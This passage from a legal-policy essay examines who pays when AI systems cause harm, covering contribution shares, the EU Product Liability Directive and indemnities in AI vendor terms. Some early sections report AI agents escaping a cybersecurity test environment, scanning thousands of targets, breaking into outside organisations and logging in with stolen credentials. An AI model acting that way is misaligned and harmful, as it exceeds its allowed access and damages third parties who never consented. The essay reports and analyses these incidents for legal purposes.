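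OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit over the Hugging Face hack appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general. Similar trouble at other labs is a weak defence on its own, since a whole industry can be careless, but it might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the time.

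The nuisance claim may suit AI agents better than OSHA's roles do, because it doesn't require a shared site. California courts ask whether the defendant created or helped create the nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, even though they didn't control the homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company didn't control its drugs after selling them. That argument would help OpenAI little, because it was running the agents itself.

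In its suit, California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution of improperly obtained money, and the profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would go to public funds. Because compensation isn't the suit's main aim, Hugging Face will probably need its own claim if it wants OpenAI to pay for the clean-up.

### Liability instead of new rules

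The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better. Donald Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It didn't say what would happen to companies that don't, and it's unclear how soon "immediately" is. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July (though it couldn't reach one of them at first), and published its report on 30 July. The GSA clause for federal contractors sets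 a clearer limit of 72 hours.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to deal with rogue agents. Few precedents establish who pays or how careful a developer has to be. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect that businesses using powerful agents will also face substantial penalties, even if they meant no harm. They share Ramakrishnan's worry that being open about dangers gives claimants evidence. A claimant's lawyer could use Anthropic's September report, in which the company calls its own models reckless.

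The administration's approach lacks the specific safety standards that make OSHA's policy work. An inspector can cite a firm for a missing guardrail because a rule already requires one. By contrast, people can normally claim damages only after they suffer a loss, and a court then decides what precaution the defendant should have taken. No comparable American rule requires a developer to test whether a cybersecurity exercise is isolated before starting it. Without specific standards, a regulator would have very little to enforce, even if it divided companies into creating, correcting and controlling roles.

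Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability. Hawley's planned bill also covers both makers and users, while Trahan's draft CLAIM Act in the House concentrates on developers.

It is sensible to hold both makers and users liable, because either can give an agent too much access. Criminal liability needs more care. Anthropic used the word "recklessness" for its models' behaviour, but a criminal court would normally ask whether people at the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. That would be hard to prove if neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. It would be easier to prove against a company that had already seen its agents escape and then ran the same test again. American workplace law is also cautious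 about criminal liability, and its main criminal penalty applies when an employer wilfully breaks a specific standard and a worker dies.

### Neighbours who never agreed

The comparison with a building site fails most clearly when an AI agent harms an organisation outside the project. Everyone working on a building site has some connection to the project, usually through a contract, and can find out who is in charge. Hugging Face had no such connection to OpenAI's test. It didn't know that there was a test or a controlling firm, so it makes little sense to call it an exposing employer with a duty to ask the controlling firm for better protection. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first report hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

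Irregular's environment had an intended boundary, but the connection was open, and nobody could have listed in advance who might be harmed if an agent got through. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Mythos 5 harmed a security company it hadn't targeted, because the company's scanner installed the malicious package along with everything else in the library.

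The law on neighbouring land is a closer match than the law on shared sites. In *Bower v Peate* (1876), an English owner hired a contractor to rebuild his house, and the excavation damaged the house next door. The contractor had agreed to support the neighbour's building, but the court still held the owner liable, in an early example of a non-delegable duty. The neighbour, much like the surgery whose records the assistant changed, hadn't agreed to the work and had no contract with anyone doing it.

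Even so, a builder knows which houses stand next to the excavation. In England and Wales it often has to notify the neighbours before digging close to their foundations, and it can photograph their walls in case of a dispute. An agent with internet access could reach almost any organisation, so a company can't notify them all or inspect their systems beforehand. It has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach.

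*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company, with a way to revoke the agent's authority. Organisations would then admit only registered agents, which would bring back something like a site gate and a named controller. This would help the surgery if the assistant asked to connect in the normal way, but it would help less if the assistant logged in with a stolen password, because the surgery's system would identify it as an ordinary member of staff.

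## Dividing the loss among several responsible companies

Suppose the patient who received the wrong dose sues all four companies behind the medication assistant and wins against each. The court awards $2,000,000 and finds the developer 40 per cent responsible, the fine-tuner 25 per cent, the integrator 20 per cent and the pharmacy chain, as deployer, 15 per cent. The fine-tuner therefore owes $500,000, but it can pay only $100,000.

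### The missing $400,000

Under proportionate liability, the other companies don't cover the missing $400,000, so the patient collects only $1,600,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full $2,000,000 from one company, which then has to seek contribution from the others.

That company won't get the full $500,000 out of the fine-tuner either, so the companies need a rule for the $400,000 shortfall. They could divide it in proportion to the shares of the three companies that can pay, which add up to 75 per cent. The developer would then bear 40/75 of the shortfall ($213,333), the integrator 20/75 ($106,667) and the pharmacy chain 15/75 ($80,000). Alternatively, the company that the patient pursued first could bear the whole shortfall. The last column of the table assumes that the patient pursued the pharmacy chain first.

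| | Proportionate liability | Joint and several, shortfall divided | Joint and several, shortfall stays with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $800,000 | $1,013,333 | $800,000 |
| Fine-tuner pays | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Integrator pays | $400,000 | $506,667 | $400,000 |
| Pharmacy chain pays | $300,000 | $380,000 | $700,000 |
| Patient loses | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

In France and Germany, when one responsible company can't pay its share of the loss, the others must cover it. Article 1317 of the French Civil Code, as translated by French Business Law, splits an insolvent debtor's share among the solvent ones, including the one that paid the claim. Section 426 of the German Civil Code also makes the other debtors cover the unpaid share. Under that section, shares are equal unless there is a reason to split them differently, but in accident cases German courts usually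 take responsibility into account.

In New Zealand, the defendant that the claimant pursues first bears the whole shortfall. The New Zealand Law Commission explained in 2014 that this happens because the other defendants never have to contribute more than their allocated shares. It recommended dividing the shortfall in proportion to responsibility. That seems fairer, since otherwise the pharmacy chain would pay an extra $320,000 just because the patient knew its name. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to order whatever contribution is "just and equitable", which seems to let a judge divide a shortfall.

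Minnesota mixes the two kinds of liability. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *604.02 Apportionment of Damages*, a defendant more than 50 per cent at fault owes the whole award, while most others owe only their own share. Courts must also reallocate amounts that a claimant can't collect, but the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014) limits this. Alice Staab was injured when her husband pushed her wheelchair through a doorway at a church school and over an unmarked five-inch drop. The jury set damages at $224,200.70 and found the diocese and her husband equally at fault. She hadn't sued her husband, and a lower court made the diocese pay his half too. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a defendant that owes only its own share can't be made to pay someone else's.

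None of the four AI companies is more than 50 per cent at fault, so on the same reasoning the patient would lose $400,000. However, Minnesota has a separate clause for products, which reallocates an uncollectible amount among the other firms in the "chain of manufacture and distribution" rather than to the claimant. That clause would fit this case well if a court accepted that the medication assistant was a product. *Staab* was about the general clause, so the patient could argue that it doesn't restrict the product clause.

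### Who should bear the risk?

The New Zealand Law Commission thought the choice depended on whether a claimant or a liable defendant should bear the risk that another defendant can't pay. It preferred to protect the claimant, who hadn't caused the loss. It also found no empirical evidence that proportionate liability was more efficient. *Government Response to Law Commission Report Liability of Multiple Defendants* accepted the Commission's conclusion, including for buildings.

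The best argument for proportionate liability is that, without it, a firm that did very little wrong may have to pay for all the harm. The Commission gave the example of a subcontractor with 5 per cent of the responsibility whose co-defendants are insolvent or have disappeared. It suggested letting judges reduce what such a firm owes in extreme cases, as long as the claimant could still recover at least half of the damages. A small fine-tuner whose adapter made a bad answer slightly more likely might need the same relief.

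New Zealand's government has since changed its position and now plans to adopt proportionate liability for building defects. A ministerial announcement in Scoop's *Biggest Building Consent System Reform In Decades* uses the Oaks Shores apartments as its example. In 2015, the owners claimed NZ$160 million for leaks. They didn't sue the property developer, which was in liquidation, so the local council was exposed to the entire claim until the parties settled. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) explains the government's plan. To reduce the risk for homeowners, the bill would also require warranties on many residential jobs and professional insurance for designers. According to the New Zealand Parliament, a committee is due to report on the bill on 29 December 2026.

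In an AI chain, the large developer is the most likely equivalent of the council, since it will still be in business when the smaller companies have closed. But the Commission sympathised with councils because they don't approve buildings for profit and can't withdraw from the job. A developer sells its model for profit and can raise its prices or refuse medical customers, so it has a much weaker case than a council for leaving the patient $400,000 short.

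Australia introduced the proportionate liability rules that the defendants tried to use in *Pafburn* after an insurance crisis that began in 2001. The rules cover property damage and economic loss but generally not personal injury, so an injured patient could still make any one of the liable companies pay in full. But if the chain sued several suppliers over its own lost sales, it would bear the risk that one of them couldn't pay. This distinction seems sensible because a business can check its suppliers' finances and a patient can't.

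### Paying before anyone sues

A company that discovers a dangerous fault may want to compensate people before they sue, but it needs to know whether it can still recover the other responsible companies' shares of the compensation. The UK Supreme Court considered this question in *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025). BDW, a property developer, had hired the engineering firm URS to do the structural design for blocks of flats. After the Grenfell fire, BDW investigated its older buildings, and in late 2019 it found defects in URS's designs for two groups of high-rise blocks.

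BDW no longer owned the buildings. No homeowner had made a claim, and the time limit for claims had passed. BDW repaired the buildings anyway in 2020 and 2021, and sued URS for the cost.

URS argued that BDW had paid voluntarily and so couldn't recover anything. The court held that English law has no such rule, although a trial judge could still ask whether BDW had acted reasonably. It also doubted that BDW had much choice. 39 Essex Chambers' *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd* (2025), a commentary by barristers, lists the reasons: the defects could have injured or killed residents, BDW was still legally liable to the homeowners even if they were too late to enforce that liability, and doing nothing could have damaged its reputation.

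The two companies also disagreed about when a right to contribution arises. BDW said it arose as soon as the homeowners suffered damage for which both companies were liable. URS said BDW first needed a judgment, an admission of liability or a settlement. The court rejected both positions and set two conditions:

- Someone has suffered damage for which both companies are liable.
- One of the companies has paid compensation for it, has agreed to pay, or is under a court order to pay.

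BDW had met the second condition by carrying out the repairs, a payment in kind that a court could value in money. A company has two years to claim contribution. According to 39 Essex Chambers, this period starts when the company pays or agrees the amount, whichever comes first.

BDW and URS were liable to the homeowners under the Defective Premises Act 1972, but claims under that Act used to expire after six years. Section 135 of the Building Safety Act 2022 extended the limit to 30 years for claims that had arisen before 28 June 2022, and treated the longer period as if it had always applied. URS argued that the extension applied only to claims brought under the 1972 Act itself. The court disagreed, partly because section 135 covers actions "by virtue of" the 1972 Act, which is broader than actions "under" it. The longer period therefore also applies to negligence and contribution claims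 that depend on liability under the 1972 Act.

The purpose of the 2022 Act supported this reading. If only the homeowners had 30 years to sue, they could make BDW pay for a 25-year-old defect while the engineer who caused it escaped liability. Property developers that found and fixed defects without waiting to be sued might be left worst off. The court decided these points on assumed facts, so BDW still had to prove its case at trial.

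In England, a pharmacy chain could use the ruling on contribution if it learned that its AI assistant had given five patients an overdose. It could pay for their treatment immediately and then claim from the AI developer, provided both companies were liable to those patients. But two years might not be long to make that claim if the chain doesn't yet know who trained the model.

The ruling would help the chain less if it rechecked 40,000 old answers and found that nobody had been hurt. The homeowners had a claim against BDW because the 1972 Act gives them a right to a properly built home, even if defects never injure anyone. Patients have no similar right to properly built software, so there would be no damage for which the chain and the developer were both liable. BDW could also sue URS directly in negligence because URS had taken on responsibility to it under their contracts, whereas the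 chain has no contract with the developer.

### How the EU directive divides the loss

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, Article 12(1) protects the injured person by allowing the companies to be held jointly and severally liable. If the integrator and the developer are both liable, the patient can collect full compensation from the integrator alone.

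Under Article 13, the integrator still owes the full amount even if a nurse at a doctor's surgery mistyped the patient's weight and the assistant failed to detect the absurd figure. But a court can reduce or refuse damages if the patient was also at fault, for example by taking the tablets after a pharmacist had warned against it.

Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the patient claim from the other companies liable under the directive. National law sets the details, including the percentages and what happens if one company is insolvent. The 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent shares could therefore differ from country to country, even though the patient's rights would be much the same.

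The pharmacy chain may fall outside Article 14 because a chain that only distributes the assistant usually isn't liable under the directive, even if it was careless with the patient's records. The integrator would then need a claim against the chain under national contribution law or the contract between them.

Companies in different countries must also work out which country's law applies. Under Article 20 of the Rome II Regulation (*Chapter V Common Rules*), the law that governs the paying company's liability to the injured person also governs its right to recover from the other liable companies. If German law makes the integrator liable to the patient, German law also determines whether the integrator can recover from a developer in California. A Californian court wouldn't have to follow that rule, so the integrator would rather bring its claim in Europe.

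### Where would 40 per cent come from?

When a balcony collapses, an engineer can measure the broken beam, compare it with the drawings and calculate the load it should have carried. This may show that the designer specified a beam that was too thin and that the builder left out two bolts. These findings don't establish that the designer was, say, 60 per cent responsible, so judges and juries choose the percentage after considering how much each mistake contributed and how bad it was.

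Courts can divide liability using very rough arithmetic. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a 9 per cent share of liability for railway companies that had owned part of a polluted site in California. The trial judge had multiplied the proportion of the land they owned (19 per cent) by the proportion of the time they had leased it out (45 per cent) and the proportion of the pollution that came from the relevant chemicals (about two-thirds). This gave about 6 per cent, which he raised by half to 9 per cent to allow for error.

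AI has no obvious equivalent. A court could measure each company's share of the computing power used in training. But in the previous section's fine-tuning example, the fine-tuner used only about 0.003 per cent as much as the developer, and its data could still have contained the wrong dose.

AI errors can also come from a combination of two companies' work. Suppose experts run the patient's question 10,000 times on each of four versions of the assistant and get these results:

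| Model | Wrong doses with the current leaflet | Wrong doses with the outdated leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned | 4 | 200 |

The fine-tuning alone adds 2 errors and the outdated leaflet alone adds 3, but together they add 198. The other 193 happen only when both are present. Perhaps the original model could detect that the leaflet was old, and the fine-tuner accidentally trained it to rely on whatever the integrator supplied. Although the experts have measured everything correctly, the court still has to decide how the fine-tuner and the integrator should share responsibility for those 193 errors. It would probably have to ask who should have tested the combination.

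Computer scientists are studying a narrower version of this problem. When several AI agents take turns on a task and fail, researchers try to find the agent and the step responsible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) calls an error "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several errors can pass this test, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* by convention calls the earliest one the root cause.

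*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead identifies the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. The choice of definition could change which company gets the blame. Suppose the integrator's search agent retrieves the outdated leaflet, a second agent works out a dose from it, and a checking agent from another supplier approves the answer. Correcting the search would have prevented the error, so the integrator is to blame under the first definition. Under the second, the other supplier is to blame, because its checking agent could still have rejected the dose and failure became inevitable only when it didn't.

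Both definitions are reasonable for engineers who want to know what to repair. A court shouldn't treat either as a finding of fault, because neither depends on whether a company was careless, and both single out one culprit when several may be responsible. They also cover only what happened while the system was running. If the second agent invented the dose, a court could identify that agent from the log but couldn't tell whether the developer or the fine-tuner had trained it on the wrong figure.

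The methods are also unreliable on long logs. According to *DCFA* (2026), existing methods depend heavily on a language model's own reasoning, and their explanations are often shallow. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) attributes some of the mistakes to repetitive and irrelevant log entries. Zhu's method found the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models, and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent may act many times (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Knowing the agent might be enough to identify a company to sue, but a lawyer would still need the step to explain what the company did wrong.

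Martin Hilbert, in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would start from people's decisions instead. He divides an AI system into layers: choosing its objective, then training, deploying, using and maintaining it. A company's share would depend on how much its choices shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was. For example, a company that sells a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll, so it is less responsible for a bad result than a company that sells a loaded die.

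This gives a court a sensible list of questions. A developer that knew its model was bad at children's doses and said nothing should pay more than one that had warned every integrator. But two judges could agree about all the decisions and still disagree about whether the developer's share was 25 or 40 per cent.

In Minnesota, a developer that is 50 per cent at fault for a $2,000,000 loss normally owes the patient $1,000,000, but at 51 per cent it owes the whole $2,000,000. It seems unwise to let one percentage point double what the developer owes when the evidence is this uncertain.

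### Logs, versions and disclosure

In the medication case, each possible cause needs a different record, and a different company probably holds it:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model learned a wrong figure | A copy of the exact model version, so that experts can ask the question again | Developer |
| The fine-tuner's data contained an error | The training data and a copy of the model after fine-tuning | Fine-tuner |
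| The assistant used an outdated leaflet | A log of the documents it retrieved and the instructions it received | Integrator |
| The patient's weight was wrong | The history of changes to the patient's record | Pharmacy chain |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes a useful minimum record for systems with several agents, consisting of each step's number, input and output, and the agent that acted. For a lawsuit, the companies would also need to record the model version and who operated each agent, and keep all these records long enough. The patient has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, but the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to keep automatic logs for a minimum of only six months.

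Article 9 of the directive helps the patient get the records. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so handing over a million lines of raw logs may not satisfy the order. The company can also ask for the patient's evidence, such as the messages describing their symptoms.

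Article 10 makes a defect easier to prove by requiring courts to presume one in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

A dose a hundred times too high looks like an obvious malfunction, but a dose 20 per cent too high for someone with weak kidneys may not. If the patient has established a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. The company can try to rebut these presumptions and the one for technically complex cases.

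The Product Liability Directive's rules on evidence help the patient much more than they help the companies divide the loss. If the integrator had deleted its logs, a court might presume that the assistant was defective, but the missing logs would make it even harder to tell whether the fine-tuner was at fault. Article 9 provides for disclosure of evidence to people claiming compensation for damage from a defective product, and an integrator seeking contribution isn't obviously one of them. It might argue that it acquired the patient's rights by paying the patient, since Article 5 allows claims by someone who has acquired those rights under national law. The integrator would be safer negotiating access to its suppliers' records before anything goes wrong.

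### Other ways to deal with missing proof

Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land, by holding each company that contributed to the harm responsible unless it proves otherwise. He would also have courts presume that an AI system is defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took enough care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

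This puts the burden on the companies that have the evidence, which is generally sensible. The patient can't inspect the fine-tuner's data. But a small integrator can't inspect the developer's model either, and it might have to pay for an error because it couldn't prove where the error came from. A fairer version would require each company to explain only the part it controlled. The integrator would produce its logs and the developer the model version, and a company that had kept no records would pay a larger share.

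A court needs a default rule for when nobody can prove what each company's share should be. If the default were equal shares, as in Germany, each of the four companies would pay $500,000 before any shortfall. The pharmacy chain would then have reason to produce records showing that its share should be only 15 per cent.

A compensation fund could avoid the argument about shares. Hilbert's models include the American vaccine injury fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose, and the pooled insurance that American nuclear operators have to buy. About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover damages because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

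A fund would probably pay the patient sooner than four companies arguing in court. But it would be harder to design for AI than for vaccines, because vaccine doses are easy to count and tax. A charge on each API request would be the same for a joke and a prescription, and it would miss open-weight models that companies run themselves. The fund would also have to decide which harms to cover. It could probably start with a narrow category, such as physical injuries from AI medical assistants, funded by a charge on the companies that sell those assistants. Hilbert sees pooling as an addition to lawsuits based on fault, and a fund could still try to recover its money from a company that had clearly been careless.

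Registration would address the separate problem of finding out who was involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. The register it proposes would cover data as well as AI agents. For the medication assistant, such a register could list the developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator, along with the version each supplied. The patient's lawyer could start with that list instead of spending a year finding the fine-tuner.

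Such a list still wouldn't show who caused the wrong dose, just as a list of the firms on a building site wouldn't show why a balcony fell. It also works only for companies that join. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework as a limit of the proposal, and leaves testing it in practice as an open question. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model anonymously has little reason to register, and an integrator that builds on that model may have nobody to claim contribution from.

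## Indemnities, liability caps and the laws that restrict them

A court might find the integrator only 20 per cent responsible for the wrong dose, but indemnities and liability caps in its contracts could still leave it paying almost the whole $2,000,000. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's losses or liabilities. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from another. Most American states restrict indemnities in construction contracts, but those laws don't cover contracts for AI.

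### Whose mistakes does an indemnity cover?

Suppose an electrical subcontractor loosens a ceiling panel in a half-finished hospital wing, and the head contractor tells people to walk underneath it. The panel falls on a visitor, who wins $1,000,000. A court finds the subcontractor 70 per cent at fault and the head contractor 30 per cent.

The visitor sues only the head contractor, which then relies on its indemnity from the electrician. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Construction Anti-Indemnity Statutes* gives a typical clause, in which the subcontractor must "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" the contractor from any claims arising out of the work. How much the electrician owes depends on which of three forms the indemnity takes, as JD Supra's *Is Your Indemnity Agreement Enforceable* explains:

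- In the broad form, the electrician covers the head contractor's whole liability, even if the head contractor alone was at fault.
- In the intermediate form, the electrician covers everything unless the head contractor alone was at fault. An electrician who was 1 per cent at fault would owe the full $1,000,000.
- In the narrow form, the electrician covers only the part that its own negligence caused, which here is $700,000.

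A narrow indemnity may count lower-tier firms' mistakes as the indemnifying party's own. Under the AIA's general conditions, for example, the head contractor's indemnity to the owner includes harm that subcontractors negligently cause. If the integrator gave the pharmacy chain a narrow indemnity for only its own mistakes, it would owe $400,000 in the medication case. If the indemnity also covered its suppliers' mistakes, it would owe $1,700,000, because it would also pay the fine-tuner's 25 per cent and the developer's 40 per cent.

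### The duty to defend

An indemnity requires one party to a contract to pay the other's judgment or settlement at the end of a case. A duty to defend requires it to pay for the other party's lawyers from the start, usually before anyone knows who was at fault.

*Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008) shows that a company can have a duty to defend even when it has no duty to indemnify. Homeowners sued over leaking windows, and the windows' manufacturer had promised to defend the property developer against claims arising from its work. A jury found that the manufacturer hadn't been negligent, but the California Supreme Court still made it pay about $131,000 towards the developer's legal costs, because the duty to defend began when the homeowners made their claims and didn't depend on the verdict.

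The same could happen with the medication assistant. Suppose the patient sues the chain, and experts eventually show that the assistant gave the right dose and the patient misread it. Nobody owes the patient anything, but the chain may have spent $300,000 on lawyers and people who can test language models. An integrator that promised to defend the chain would have to pay that bill.

California has since eased the duty for most commercial subcontractors. They can either take over the defence of claims about their own work or pay a reasonable share of the head contractor's costs.

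### Why most American states stepped in

Head contractors used to make subcontractors promise to pay even for the head contractors' own negligence. According to CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims, a subcontractor had to accept this clause or go without the job. Chambers' *Transferring Risk in the Wake of Anti-indemnity Statutes* adds that businesses often write these clauses without regard to who caused the loss. State legislatures responded with anti-indemnity statutes, partly because the terms were unfair and partly because a firm that never pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

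About 45 states have an anti-indemnity statute. The most recent dated count, in Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *50 State Legal Matrix* (2023), found 45 as of January 2023. *A Contractor's Guide*, an article on Nebraska's statute, counts 44, and the law firm Williams Kastner counts 46. JD Supra lists eight states with no statute or only a very limited one, which would leave 42. The totals differ mainly because some statutes are so narrow that lawyers disagree about whether to include them. Wyoming's, for example, applies to wells and mines. Alabama has no statute, and its courts generally enforce an indemnity for the protected party's own negligence if the wording is clear, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *50 State Survey* (2021).

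It's also hard to tell how strict each statute is. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company that checked the statutes in October, lists Virginia among the states that void an indemnity only when the protected party was solely at fault. But Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip* interprets a Virginia court decision as stricter. Under that interpretation, a firm that is 40 per cent responsible can promise to pay 40 per cent of the damages but not all of them.

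Three of the best-known statutes would give different results for the falling ceiling panel if the electrician had signed an intermediate indemnity:

| State | What the statute voids | What the electrician owes under the indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| California, Civil Code section 2782.05 | Cover for the head contractor's active negligence | $700,000 |
| Texas, Insurance Code chapter 151 | Cover for the head contractor's negligence or other fault | $700,000 |
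| New York, General Obligations Law section 5-322.1 | A promise to cover the head contractor's negligence, in whole or in part | Possibly nothing |

California's general rule, in section 2782, voids construction indemnities that cover a party for its sole negligence. Section 2782.05, which applies to most commercial subcontracts signed since 2013, is stricter. Under that section, the indemnity's reach depends on whether the head contractor was "actively" negligent. Telling people to walk under a loose panel is active negligence. Merely failing to notice the panel may not be, and the electrician could then owe the full $1,000,000.

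Texas doesn't make this distinction, but its statute has an exception for injuries to employees of the indemnifying firm or its subcontractors. If the panel had hit one of the electrician's own employees, the electrician could again owe the full amount. The statute also doesn't apply to single-family houses.

New York's highest court held in *Itri Brick* (1997) that a clause making the subcontractor pay for everything is void if the head contractor was partly negligent. The head contractor couldn't use the clause even to recover the subcontractor's share, though it might still have a claim for contribution. Lawyers learned to add the words "to the fullest extent permitted by law", and in *Brooks v. Judlau* (2008) the same court let a head contractor whose contract had that wording recover the part of the loss that wasn't its own fault. Under a clause with that wording, the electrician would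 owe $700,000.

New York still allows a full indemnity for a firm that did nothing wrong. An owner who is liable under the scaffold law but was not negligent can therefore recover the full amount from the contractor that failed to provide a safe ladder. An AI version would need the same exception, so that a deployer that is liable for its suppliers' mistakes, but made none itself, can get all its money back.

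None of these statutes helps the integrator now. According to a survey filed with the Maine Legislature, most apply only to construction contracts, which typically means agreements to build, alter, repair or demolish something.

### What AI developers promise their customers

AI developers indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims, but not against injury claims. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a paying customer, and cover any judgment, if someone claims that the customer's authorised use of the service or its output violates their intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give API customers similar cover for output. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data as well as its output. If a publisher found text from its drug encyclopedia in the medication assistant's answers, the integrator might be able to use one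 of these indemnities, but it couldn't use one for the patient's injury claim.

Customers can lose this cover by changing the product or combining it with others. Anthropic's doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's modifications or from combining the service with outside technology or content, and OpenAI has similar exclusions. A medication assistant always combines a model with other software and leaflets, so an integrator may have little protection even against a claim by the publisher.

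The indemnities are less clear about fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Business terms*, which it has since replaced, excluded "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone else from the indemnity for the service itself. Its services agreement of May 2025 mentions only "modification", which could still include fine-tuning. OpenAI's current service terms exclude claims over output where the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. Google's terms, as quoted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, have a similar exclusion. These exclusions suggest that a customer who fine-tunes on data it has the right to use can keep its cover for output. That seems fair, since a developer can't easily check who owns a customer's data.

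Customers have to give indemnities too, and these can be much wider. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must defend and indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's applications. If the patient sued OpenAI because its model had learned a wrong dosage in its original training, the claim would still be related to the integrator's application. Read literally, the clause would make the integrator pay for OpenAI's own mistake, as a broad-form indemnity would in construction.

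A court might not read the agreement that way. California law governs it for most customers outside Europe, and California courts are generally reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. But OpenAI could make that requirement clear by adding a sentence to the next version.

Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs, or to use that breaks its usage policy or certain other restrictions. The medication assistant probably breaks that policy. The customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement, but ordinary negligence isn't on that list.

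The liability caps are almost identical. Anthropic and OpenAI each limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI kept its cap in the version of its terms dated January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Google Cloud's standard terms also have a 12-month cap, and ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* describes one at the French developer Mistral.

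| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its inputs, and use that breaks the usage policy or certain other rules | Its applications and content, and use that breaks the agreement | Its data and applications, and use that breaks Google's policies |
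| Cap on the developer's other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Does the cap limit the customer's indemnity? | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to the integrator. If the patient sues the integrator, the developer's liability to the integrator is normally capped at a year's fees. If the patient sues the developer instead, and the customer's indemnity applies, the integrator must repay the developer, with no cap on the amount.

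The US government gets better terms. In April 2026 the GSA approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies that omits the customer's indemnity and doesn't cap liability for injury or death resulting from OpenAI's negligence. Omitting the indemnity probably had little to do with hard bargaining, because federal law mostly prevents agencies from giving open-ended indemnities. The exception to the cap is what the integrator needs. Under that contract, a veterans' hospital could recover far more than a year's fees if a wrong dose from the model injured a patient and OpenAI had been negligent.

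### How a $400,000 share becomes a $1,840,000 bill

In the medication case, the pharmacy chain pays the patient $2,000,000. The integrator had promised the chain a full indemnity, so it reimburses the whole amount, including the 15 per cent that was the chain's own fault. An intermediate indemnity would have the same effect, because the chain wasn't solely to blame.

The integrator then turns to its suppliers. The developer's fault share is $800,000, but the integrator paid it only $60,000 in fees over the past year, and in this example the cap covers contribution claims as well as claims for breach of contract. The fine-tuner's share is $500,000, but it has only $100,000. The integrator therefore bears:

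$2,000,000 − $60,000 − $100,000 = $1,840,000

That is 4.6 times its own fault share of $400,000. The extra $1,440,000 consists of $740,000 that the developer avoids through its cap, $400,000 that the fine-tuner can't pay, and $300,000 that the chain avoids through its indemnity.

An anti-indemnity statute copied from construction would deal only with the last and smallest of these amounts. The construction statutes are mainly about indemnities and usually leave caps alone. California's even confirms, in section 2782.5, that the parties to a construction contract can agree to limit certain liabilities between them. The table shows what each company would bear if the law changed the indemnity, the cap or both:

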